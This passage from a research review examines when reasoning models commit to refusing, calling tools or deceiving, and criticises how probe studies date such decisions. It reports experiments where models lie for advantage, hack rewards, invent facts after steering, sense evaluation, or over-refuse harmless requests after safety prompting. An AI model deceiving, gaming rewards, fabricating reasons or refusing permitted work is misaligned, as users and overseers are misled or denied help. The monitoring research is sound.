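The probe has the best F1 for every model, and Chan and colleagues conclude that hidden states predict the response better than the text does. On PR-AUC, however, the probe and the best text method are about equal for two models, and the text method is ahead for the distilled Llama.

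The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from examples of how these particular models respond, while using the harmful-text classifiers meant assuming that a harmful trace leads to a harmful response. But in a smaller test with 60 traces, computer science students who had studied 100 of the probe's labelled training examples did worse than those who hadn't. They said afterwards that they had relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

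Chan and colleagues then used the probe on partial traces to forecast the response that would follow the complete trace. F1 rose roughly linearly, from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They compared these scores with a random guesser's F1 of 27, which is a weak baseline. If 27% of responses are refusals, a classifier that always predicts refusal gets an F1 of 42.5, so the forecast from the prompt alone was only a little better than a trivial rule.

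Accuracy also depended on how far ahead the probe was predicting. With 30 to 40 sentences already written, probes trained to predict the response 50 sentences later had an F1 of 50 to 60. With five or fewer already written, their F1 was 35 to 40. Probes trained only on responses given immediately predicted these later responses better than the purpose-built probes did. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the outcome is largely settled early. The purpose-built probes may also have had less training data, since each was trained for one combination of sentences already written and sentences still to come.

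Chan and colleagues' probes needed about half the trace to forecast the outcome reliably, while those of Ri and colleagues worked at the first token. The two studies used different models, prompts and probes. Chan and colleagues read a single layer and applied a probe trained on later positions to the early ones, where it may not work well. Their weak early readings are therefore poor evidence that the outcome was still undecided. Chrabąszcz and colleagues could predict harmful responses well from the first 5% of the trace.

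### Prompts that leave the outcome to the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for cases in which the trace determines whether the model refuses or complies. They generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then five responses from each trace. An automatic grader scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

If the prompt fixes the outcome, all 25 scores are about the same. If the trace fixes it, the scores vary between traces but hardly at all within one. For example, if half the traces always lead to a score of 0 and half to a score of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all responses and 0 within each trace. In all four models tested, fixing the trace reduced the variation for a sizeable share of prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003, so its response was almost completely determined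 by the time it stopped thinking.

To find out where in the trace a model settles on refusing or complying, the researchers selected prompts with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within a trace. In practice, these were prompts where two or three of the five traces led to compliance. They randomly chose 32 of them for each of two models, the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B. They then restarted the model ten times from the end of each sentence in the trace and let it finish the trace and the response.

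In the distilled Llama, the variation between continuations fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after just one, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually over the trace. The selection guarantees that both curves start high and end near zero, so the finding is how they fall. The individual GPT-OSS-20B traces shown in the paper also change gradually, which suggests that the gradual average doesn't come from abrupt changes at different points. But these traces cover only three prompts, and ten continuations give only a rough estimate of the variation.

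The early drop in the distilled Llama means that the model is unlikely to be deciding at the refusal cliff at the end of its trace, at least on prompts like these. By then, nearly every continuation would have ended the same way.

Yamaguchi and colleagues next fixed only the opening sentence and generated 15 continuations from it. For one prompt, they tried five openings that restated the same request in slightly different words. The average compliance score was 0.00 when the opening said "someone is asking me" about the topic and 0.98 when it began "I'm trying to figure out" the same thing. The openings had similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, and that model may have inherited the same associations.

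These two sentences mean nearly the same thing but give the model different roles. The first presents the information as something another person wants, which leaves room for the model to object, while the second presents the problem as one the model has already taken on. This difference doesn't fully explain the scores, because a third opening also began "I'm trying to figure out" and led to a score of only 0.18.

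As in the earlier example of the two actresses' names, the random sampling of the first few words determines the outcome in such a case, so a probe at the end of the prompt could at best estimate the probability that the model will refuse.

Choosing the first words of a model's reasoning can change whether it refuses or complies, even where a probe could have predicted the outcome. When Yang and colleagues made two distilled models begin their reasoning with the word "Safety", the share of harmful responses on StrongReject fell from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in the other. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports that a brief safety reminder is needed only in the first few steps of reasoning.

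Starting a reasoning trace with a short safety sentence may make a model more cautious in general without helping it judge the request. In tests by Ri and colleagues, such a sentence cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 49%.

### How many prompts can still be open

A high probe score at the first token is compatible with a decisive first sentence because the two results concern different prompts. Suppose that three quarters of all prompts always lead to the same outcome, with equal numbers of refusals and compliances. The other quarter are equally likely to end in either, and the trace determines which. The best possible probe at the end of the prompt would classify all of the first group and half of the second correctly, giving a balanced accuracy of 87.5% and an AUROC of 0.97.

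The 88% balanced accuracy that Ri and colleagues report could therefore occur even if the outcome were still open for a large minority of prompts. The true share is probably smaller than a quarter, since a real probe also makes mistakes on prompts with a fixed outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their thresholds so that each model would have at least 32 prompts to study, or 1.6% of the total, so the group with the most evenly divided outcomes could be very small. The share also depends on the prompts, since openly harmful requests will leave fewer outcomes open than borderline ones.

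The models may differ as well. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models imitate the form of deliberation without much of its function, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety rules in its trace. The stance experiment offers some support for this. GPT-OSS-20B changed its stance least often of the four models, but about 28% of its changes affected the outcome, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason through distillation. But the models also differ in size and design, so neither study can attribute the difference to training alone.

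## When a model settles on an action

Whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no choice, like whether to refuse, and the prompt often contains all the information needed to make it. Probes can predict these calls before the model writes any reasoning. Other actions, such as speaking up in a conversation or picking a move in a maze, become predictable much later.

### Tool calls before any reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues, who supplied the song example, studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. About 57% of the questions in the first, When2Call, need a tool. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. For the second, BFCL, they mixed requests that the available tool can handle with requests that no available tool fits.

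They labelled each trace by whether the model called a tool and trained a separate logistic regression for each combination of layer and position. They used roughly every fourth layer and nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token of the response.

Before the model began reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It fell noticeably about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The first and last readings pointed to the same action more than 80% of the time, and the last reading almost always matched what the model did.

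The first reading therefore pointed to the wrong action in up to a fifth of cases. Either the probe made a mistake or the reasoning changed the outcome, and only resampling from the end of the prompt could show which. The 80% agreement should also be compared with chance, because two unrelated readings that each favoured a tool 57% of the time would still agree in 51% of cases.

The early signal may partly reflect whether a tool fits the request. BFCL's two halves differ in this respect, and a competent model will usually call a tool when one fits and not otherwise. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) labeled a tool necessary if the model failed the task without it. A probe at the last token before generation predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, although the models didn't always act on the need. A hidden state can therefore show that a tool is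 needed without showing that the model will call one.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) probed for the action itself, whether the model calls a tool, on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. Across many layers and positions, the probe reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If calls and non-calls were equally common and the probe had the same error rate on each, 0.4 would correspond to 70% accuracy. The signal was strongest in late layers and near the last tokens.

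### Why the reading dips

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip at 5% reflects uncertainty that reasoning introduces, perhaps to check the decision. But the model still has the whole prompt at that point, so the dip must come from the limits of what a probe can read from a single token.

A likely cause is that the tokens differ between traces. Just before the reasoning, every trace is at the same point in the template. In the steering tests described below, unsteered traces averaged about 160 to 1,060 tokens, depending on the group, so 5% is about 8 to 53 tokens in. At that point the model may still be restating the request, with one trace at a comma and another in the middle of a function name. A pooled probe trained at the same position would show whether the information is still available from earlier tokens.

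GPT-OSS-20B had the same dip at medium and high reasoning effort. Its early readings agreed with its final one less often than the other two models' did.

### Steering towards or away from a tool call

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, the researchers added a vector to the model's hidden states at one layer:

v = average state before tool calls − average state before other responses

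new state = old state + αv

Both averages come from the token just before the reasoning. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. For each direction, the researchers used 100 held-out examples in which the model had originally done the opposite. At the highest strength tested, these shares changed:

| Model and benchmark | Call to no call | No call to call |
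|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning, BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers tried a vector of similar size that separates true from false statements in a logic task. It changed none of the decisions, so the effect doesn't come from simply disturbing the network.

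However, the experiment doesn't isolate the moment before reasoning. The researchers computed the vector from that moment but applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout generation. A changed action could therefore come from steering in the middle of the trace or at the start of the response. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first, as one would expect if some of the effect builds up as the model writes.

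Steering worked best on prompts that the model reasoned about at length without steering. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, unsteered traces were longer on average for prompts where steering changed the decision than for those where it did not. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens when steering towards a call. The vector may mostly change close decisions.

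### Invented reasons for the new action

Steering also changed the written reasoning. In the song example, the steered Qwen3-4B again wrote that set_volume only adjusts the volume. It then wrote that the user might want the song played through that function, and set the volume to 100.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered traces into six categories. On When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, parameter values or user intentions. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering away from a call more often produced long hedging. In one case, Qwen3-4B questioned whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details instead of searching for a hair salon.

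The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of traces. Esakkiraja and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 1 in 36, but that is the chance that two judges choosing at random both pick one particular category. The chance that they agree on any of the six categories is 1 in 6, still far below the observed rate.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the trace often rationalises a decision already made. But some invention was unavoidable, because they were steering the model toward tool calls on prompts where it had originally made none. If no tool fits or a required value is missing, the model can only end the trace in a call by making something up or ignoring the problem. And since the vector was active while the model wrote the trace, the invented reason may have helped to produce the call. Ordinary traces, where nobody steers the model against the evidence in the prompt, could be quite different.

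### Deciding whether to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B reads an ongoing conversation between several people and decides whether to join in or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, someone has stated a wrong fact or the group needs a definition. Before the reasoning began, the probe barely beat a text baseline, with an AUROC of 0.664 against 0.631. Its AUROC stayed near that level through three quarters of the trace and reached 0.976 at the end.

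Mendi and Bent conclude from their study that the decision forms late and doesn't emerge gradually. Their data support the first claim better than the second. They took readings only at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the chain of thought, so they can't distinguish a steady rise over the last quarter from a jump in the last sentence. The final reading may also come from the written conclusion, and the 0.631 baseline doesn't account for this because it uses only the conversation.

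The first half of the trace seems to move decisions towards the eventual outcome. When the model had to decide after half of its reasoning, 27.7% of its decisions differed from the original ones, compared with 40.3% when neutral filler of the same length replaced the reasoning. A probe at the halfway point did little better than the baseline, but a single-token probe trained on fewer than 200 cases could easily miss a weak signal.

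Before the reasoning began, a different probe predicted from the hidden states which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 0.34. The kind of help is a property of the conversation, so the early signal shows that the model has understood what it read, which it could do without having decided to speak.

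### Why tool calls are readable earlier

The two studies differ most obviously in how much work the prompt leaves to the model. Checking whether set_volume can play a song takes one comparison. Judging whether a remark would help a group is harder, and Qwen3-8B isn't very good at it, though reasoning clearly changes what it does. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Reasoning reduced that to 23.2%, but the model then missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken.

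The choice of test cases also affects the early reading. The silent cases in *Why2Speak* came largely from ordinary dialogue, while the others came from scenarios written to need help, so a probe could score well by recognising the source. To prevent this, the researchers tested the probe within each family of similar scenarios, and early readings fell close to the text baseline. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report separate results for each type of request. The low early readings in *Why2Speak*, however, come from three-line conversations. On full conversations, before the reasoning, the probe found a modest signal that the text baseline missed.

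Training can also move a decision earlier. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe read that decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text baseline. But this model outputs its decision as the next token, so the hidden state must already contain it, as with the named answers that Han and colleagues probed. Comparing this model with the original mixes the effect of training with the effect of removing the reasoning. Probing the original model when it also answers immediately would separate the two effects.

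### Choosing a move in a grid

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a model settling on an action. In it, gpt-oss-20b navigated a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers tracked 1,276 decisions with forced answers. They interrupted each trace at up to 80 points, typically 20 tokens apart, and recorded the model's probabilities for the four moves. This gave 98,310 partial traces. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the most likely move never changed again. These were the median positions, as a share of the trace:

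| Event | Median position |
|---|---|
| The text first mentions a move as a candidate | 0.30 |
| The most likely move stops changing | 0.49 |
| The eventual move's probability stays above 0.8 | 0.65 |

Textual commitment, defined separately, is the first concluding sentence that names the eventual move, provided no later sentence names a different one. Only 753 decisions had such a sentence. In all but one of them, the forced answer settled before that sentence appeared, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

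The definitions nearly guarantee that order. Once the text states a move and mentions no other, a forced answer will usually repeat it. The rule about later sentences also pushes textual commitment towards the end of the trace. Across all decisions, a median of 524 tokens of reasoning remained after the forced answer settled, so the 523-token lead may mostly reflect how much text was left.

Okcu and colleagues describe the process as gradual. On average, the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter, and the most likely move changed six times per decision. The chance of a change at the next reading fell from 0.133 in the first tenth to 0.019 in the last tenth.

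Much of this would also happen by chance. The driftless random walk between two answers, described earlier, has a median commitment point of 0.50. With 77 readings, the study's average, it would switch about five times, and the chance of a switch would fall from about 0.16 to 0.04. The comparison is rough because the agent had four moves rather than two. Still, a median of 0.49 isn't evidence of a moment of decision. The low switching rate at the end is better evidence that the preference settles.

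The model's writing after the commitment point also makes it doubtful that the decision was complete. Before that point, 68% of the sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, 45% worked on the problem. The forced answer may often have been a good guess that the model had yet to work out.

The prompt also had some influence. With no reasoning, the average probability of the move eventually chosen was 0.66 when that move was "right" and 0.14 when it was "up" or "down". Moves to the right also had the earliest median commitment point, at 0.39, and moves down had the latest, at 0.61. A default preference for one move can therefore look like an early decision when that move is the final choice.

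### Whether beliefs settle before the action

If the model changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about the grid, its beliefs about the grid should change at the same time. To test this, Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions at each sentence of its reasoning in 46 decisions, covering the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. Accuracy was 82.8% before the model committed to a move and 83.0% afterwards. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with any of the six answers switching between right and wrong.

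These beliefs were about as accurate before the action settled as after, as expected, since the grid was in the prompt throughout. The questions also didn't test the hard part, finding a route. A model can correctly report that the cell to its left is free and still need to compute whether going left leads to the key. In three cases, though, the model chose a direction that it had correctly reported as blocked.

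The "belief-action gap" in the title measures how much value the chosen move loses compared with the best move given the model's beliefs. The researchers decoded those beliefs from hidden states and inferred the values from the model's choices. In a larger set of 3,194 decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Reasoning seems to have made the action more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though the model's exact location became harder to decode, with accuracy on new states falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of new actions after reasoning.

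The forced answer was still easy to change late in the process. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the second most likely move was correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the forced answer always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was at least 0.95, the answer still switched in 62.5% of cases. The model might have recovered if it had been allowed to continue reasoning, as it usually did in the planted-error experiment on mathematics.

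Changing the hidden states had much less effect. Adding a vector associated with a particular move to the hidden states of the last 12 or fewer reasoning tokens produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the hidden states in that window with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Esakkiraja and colleagues had far more success, but they steered throughout generation and tested different models with only two possible actions.

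### Deception and reward hacking

The clearest curves for deception come from resampling. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) placed four reasoning models in five situations where lying gives an advantage, including a card game with bluffing and the sale of a used car with hidden defects. They never told the models to deceive. They restarted traces 50 times from the end of each selected sentence and counted how many continuations ended in deception.

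A rise of more than 0.3 at a single sentence counted as a commitment to deceive. The share of deceptive traces with such a rise ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, and the rise came, on average, 57 to 67% of the way through the trace. For three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no such rise. Those traces may have moved towards deception in smaller steps, or been likely to end in deception from the start.

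The second explanation could fit GPT-OSS-20B, where 71.0% of honest traces had an equally large jump towards honesty. If the model's probability of deceiving starts at 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2 in a deceptive trace but can fall by up to 0.8 in an honest one.

The late average position partly reflects how Merrill and Srivastava chose their cases. They kept only starting situations that had produced both an honest and a deceptive trace, which excludes any where the prompt fixes the outcome. To save computation, they also tested only 14 or 15 points per trace, searching for the largest rise. They report long flat stretches between jumps, but they sampled those stretches most sparsely.

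A classifier given the last hidden state of a sentence could recognise commitments to deceive in a new situation with an AUROC of 0.645 to 0.714, compared with 0.544 for the best classifier based on word counts. The low word-count score doesn't mean the text contains no sign of the commitments, because the vocabulary of a card game is of little use for recognising them in a car sale. When human readers saw an excerpt that stopped just before the commitment sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases. With the sentence included, this rose to 78.7%.

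*Think Before You Lie* (2026) tracked gemma-3-4b-it's reasoning about moral dilemmas by forcing an answer after each sentence, in traces where the model's immediate answer differed from its answer after reasoning. Stretches where the forced answer was deceptive were shorter than honest ones and more likely to flip, so an early deceptive reading was a poor guide to the final choice.

Token-level probe curves exist for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of reward hacking and plotted a classifier's average reading for every 64 tokens of reasoning. The reading started high and declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training examples showed reward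 hacking, and was more even when the share was larger.

These curves can't show when a model decides to cheat. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish the hidden states of a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from those of one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, so every token from the first model counted as a positive example, whatever the model was doing at the time. The late rise in Qwen could simply mean that the two versions write similarly at first and differ more towards the end.

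## What a linear readout can get wrong about timing

The reward-hacking classifier learned to tell two models apart because that was enough to fit its training data. Probes of decisions can go wrong in the same way. Training favours any feature that separates the two groups of traces, and the easiest one to find is often a difference between their prompts.

### Recognising the prompt

Suppose a model always calls a tool on half of a researcher's prompts and never does on the other half. A probe that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt gets an AUROC of 1.0 at every token from the end of the prompt onward. It would get the same scores whether the model decided while reading the request or in the last sentence of its reasoning, so the scores can't show when the model decided. The BFCL requests that Esakkiraja and colleagues used come close to this case, because one part of the set contains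 only requests that no available tool fits.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the effect:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within prompts) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between prompts)

λ is the share of positive-negative pairs in which both traces come from the same prompt. A score that depends only on the prompt is the same for all of that prompt's traces, so every within-prompt pair is a tie and the within-prompt AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one trace per prompt, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts. Ri and colleagues used one trace per prompt for their first-token probe.

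Sampling more traces doesn't help if the researcher still pools them. With 100 prompts and ten traces from each, split evenly between the two classes, only 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs share a prompt. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a study of confidence scores, an average of 99.05% of pairs came from different questions. One score had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss the weaker result on same-question pairs.

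A predictor can predict well whether an attempt will succeed without using its trace. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to maths problems and scored each one by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Many published probes of hidden states score in that range.

### Sampling many traces from one prompt

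The remedy is to generate many traces from each prompt and compare only traces from the same prompt. Joey David had used the first four tokens of reasoning to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut re-examined this result using 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, generated by the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1. At token 4, a similar probe got a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The within-problem AUROC stayed near chance at all ten positions up to token 512.

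The pooled curve would also have been misleading about timing. It fell to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 on, as if the outcome of the attempt were more settled at the start than later. Bulut attributes the drop to the state at the latest token, which reflects the problem less and less as the model writes. The same effect may contribute to the early dip in the tool-call curves.

The hidden states did contain some information about the individual attempt. After Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, a newly trained probe reached 0.556 at token 32. Three problems accounted for most of the signal at token 4, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92 within each. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. Apparently the model sometimes skipped the reasoning and went straight to an answer, and this was detectable from its first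 few tokens.

A probe's AUROC can be much lower within a prompt than across prompts, even at the end of a trace. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect wrong solutions and got an AUROC of 0.953 across different problems for Qwen2.5-3B. They then sampled five traces for each of 50 problems. On the 18 problems with both right and wrong answers, wrong traces scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. For Qwen2.5-14B the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.54 under the same assumption. Their claim that the model "knows" from the first step is based on an AUROC of 0.787, which they did not check within problems.

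A fixed-prompt test requires prompts on which the model's behaviour varies. A prompt with k traces, s of them positive, gives s(k − s) pairs, so 50 traces give 625 pairs if the outcomes split evenly and only 49 if one trace differs from the rest. The researcher should hold out whole prompts for testing, because otherwise the probe can memorise how each prompt usually ends.

Comparing traces from the same prompt has two limits. Before the model samples its first token, all traces from a prompt have the same hidden state, so the within-prompt AUROC is 0.5 whatever the model has computed. At that point, it is better to compare the probe's reading with the share of resampled traces that end in each outcome. The design also can't use prompts that always lead to the same outcome, which may be the large majority for refusal.

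### What a text baseline has to include

Even among traces from one prompt, a probe may just be picking up on the words the model has sampled so far. A text baseline can reveal this if it gets the same text as the hidden state, meaning the whole prompt and the trace up to that token. Yuan and colleagues instead used a word-count classifier on only the first reasoning step, which had an AUROC of 0.590 against the probe's 0.787. They attribute the gap to knowledge that the model conceals. But the hidden state also reflects the problem, which the classifier wasn't given, so the gap could come from the problem's difficulty.

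The baseline also has to be a good classifier. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) trained an ensemble of decision trees on eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracks. The ensemble predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both. A logistic regression on the same features did worse and would have made the probe look better. Both of the probe's leads over the ensemble were under 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for evidence that the probe used hidden information. But adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the prediction, so the hidden states contributed something.

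Bulut's baseline used only the model's identity and facts about the question, such as its difficulty rating and length. Its AUROC was 0.83, and adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.85. The test covered only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the gain was −0.05 to +0.17, so the measurements could still provide a moderate benefit.

A probe that predicts when something happens in a trace should be compared with a simple timing baseline. Subhnil and colleagues used resampling to find the step where a wrong trace becomes unrecoverable, which they define as the point after which the chance of a correct answer never again exceeds 10%. These steps tend to come late, so their baseline rule predicts a late step from the length of the trace alone. A probe trained to find the step in Qwen3-4B's traces did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. The average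 of five such probes beat it in one of two training set-ups. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the one probe they tested was less accurate than the rule in all five runs.

Timing is hard to identify partly because the definition depends on what happens later in the trace, which a probe reading only the text so far can't always predict. Still, a probe can predict the outcome with an AUROC of 0.81 and be worse than a length rule at finding when a trace went wrong. Studies of commitment points could include an equally simple baseline, such as always guessing the median position from the training traces.

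### Probes that follow the wording

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that probes depend heavily on how a prompt is worded or which dataset it came from. In one test set from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), truthful answers were given under a default system prompt and false ones under a prompt that set up a lying persona, so the system prompt alone identified every lie. Most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on this set, but many dropped sharply when true and false answers appeared under the same persona prompt. A probe trained on examples with conflicting instructions still reached 0.976, so the problem lay in the training data rather than in linear probes themselves.

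In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests was 98.8% accurate on data like its training set but 7.5% accurate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from another source. It correctly classified 90.6% of an unfamiliar set of harmless requests, so it was classifying nearly everything in the new data as harmless. Its threshold may have been wrong for that data while its ranking remained useful. An AUROC computed over both new sets together would show whether the probe still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones.

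A prompt's wording can determine a probe study's conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for whether a model senses that it is being evaluated. Researchers build these probes by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that don't. Changing only the announcement altered the probes' scores and whether those scores rose or fell with model size. Two published studies had disagreed about that trend, and Noël could reproduce either result by choosing the prompt. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one task, a shorter prompt reduced a probe's recall, the share of positive cases it finds, by 23.7 percentage points.

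A probe trained to read decisions in one kind of text can fail on another. *Why2Speak* trained a probe on three-line conversations and found that it performed near chance on complete ones. A probe trained on complete conversations could read the decisions in them. A reasoning trace also changes style, from restating the request to working on it and then drafting a response. If a probe responds to style, its reading could jump when the model starts a new kind of paragraph, even if the model made no decision there.

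Controls for wording can also remove the information a probe is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three benchmarks, one for each type. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they removed everything in the hidden states that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But because each type had its own benchmark, removing the benchmark also removed the label, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the types of reasoning perfectly. A test that included several types of reasoning in the same format would better distinguish these explanations.

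### False early onsets

Researchers often date a decision to the first token where the probe crosses a threshold. Suppose the probe crosses it falsely at 0.1% of tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false crossing in a 2,000-token trace is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or 86%. If the model actually decided at token 1,500, the probe would already have crossed falsely in 78% of traces, so this method would usually date the decision too early.

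A persistence rule requires the reading to stay above the threshold for a set number of tokens. Real readings are correlated, so false alarms can last for several tokens. If errors were independent, requiring three tokens in a row would eliminate nearly all false alarms. Suppose instead that false alarms affect 0.1% of tokens and each has a 90% chance of continuing to the next token. They then come in runs of ten tokens on average, and about 18% of 2,000-token traces contain at least one run. Requiring three tokens removes only a fifth of these runs, but requiring 45 removes 99%. Researchers can choose the number by measuring how long false alarms last in held-out traces that don't end in the outcome.

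Resampled curves need persistence rules too. Bulut counted a breakthrough when at least three of four continuations succeeded and the same held at the next position tested. If the true chance of success is 0.5, one position passes by luck 31% of the time and two in a row about 10%. The last position has no successor, so there Bulut ran four more continuations and required at least six successes out of eight, which happens by luck 14% of the time. The repeat confirmed 13 of 16 candidates for one of the two models and rejected the only candidate for the other.

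A researcher can also set the threshold using whole traces, by taking the highest reading from each held-out trace that ends without the outcome and choosing a threshold that only 5% of these maxima exceed. For 2,000 independent tokens, that corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.0026% per token. Such a strict threshold makes false early dates rarer, but it will detect some real decisions late.

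Searching over many layers and positions can produce a high score by luck. With 50 traces of each outcome and no real signal, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, so the best of 90 independent probes would score about 0.64. The expected best score is somewhat lower in practice because neighbouring layers give similar readings. Luck can't explain the tool-call scores above 0.95, but it matters for weaker results. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes at the best position, just before the reasoning, had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. On two of the four, the confidence interval included chance.

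Choosing the probe on data separate from the final test data removes this advantage. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. It used one dataset to pick the best layer for each training set, then validated the six selected probes separately. *Why2Speak* selected layers using only the training part of each split. A researcher who also wants to identify the earliest readable position needs held-out data for that choice too.

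Shuffling the labels shows how high a curve can get by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the outcomes among the traces, repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer, and plots the result. After a few hundred repetitions, the real curve has to rise above the level that only 5% of the shuffled curves reach anywhere along their length. Every token in a trace must get the same shuffled label, because shuffling labels token by token destroys the correlation between tokens and makes the chance level look too low.

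The measured chance level may differ from the theoretical one. In *Why2Speak*, the shuffled-label accuracy for the five kinds of help was 0.29, well above the 0.20 expected from guessing. To control for prompt recognition, the researcher has to shuffle outcomes among traces from the same prompt, because shuffling across prompts also breaks the link between prompt and outcome.

### When the information is there but the probe misses it

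A low reading at token t doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Attention lets every later token draw on earlier hidden states, so the model could record a choice at token 40 and look it up at token 900, even if the states in between don't contain it. This could be why refusing and complying traces become harder to separate in the middle, even though Ri and colleagues found that resampled outcomes rarely change after the first fifth of the trace.

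Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show that useful information can be spread unevenly over a chain of thought. They gave a model a question and asked for only the answer, but replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with one from a written chain of thought on the same question. They did this for every token of the chain in three late layers. On average over 25 tasks, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answer. Some of these successful states came from chains that had ended in a wrong answer. The other states may have held relevant information in a form the model couldn't use at that point in the prompt.

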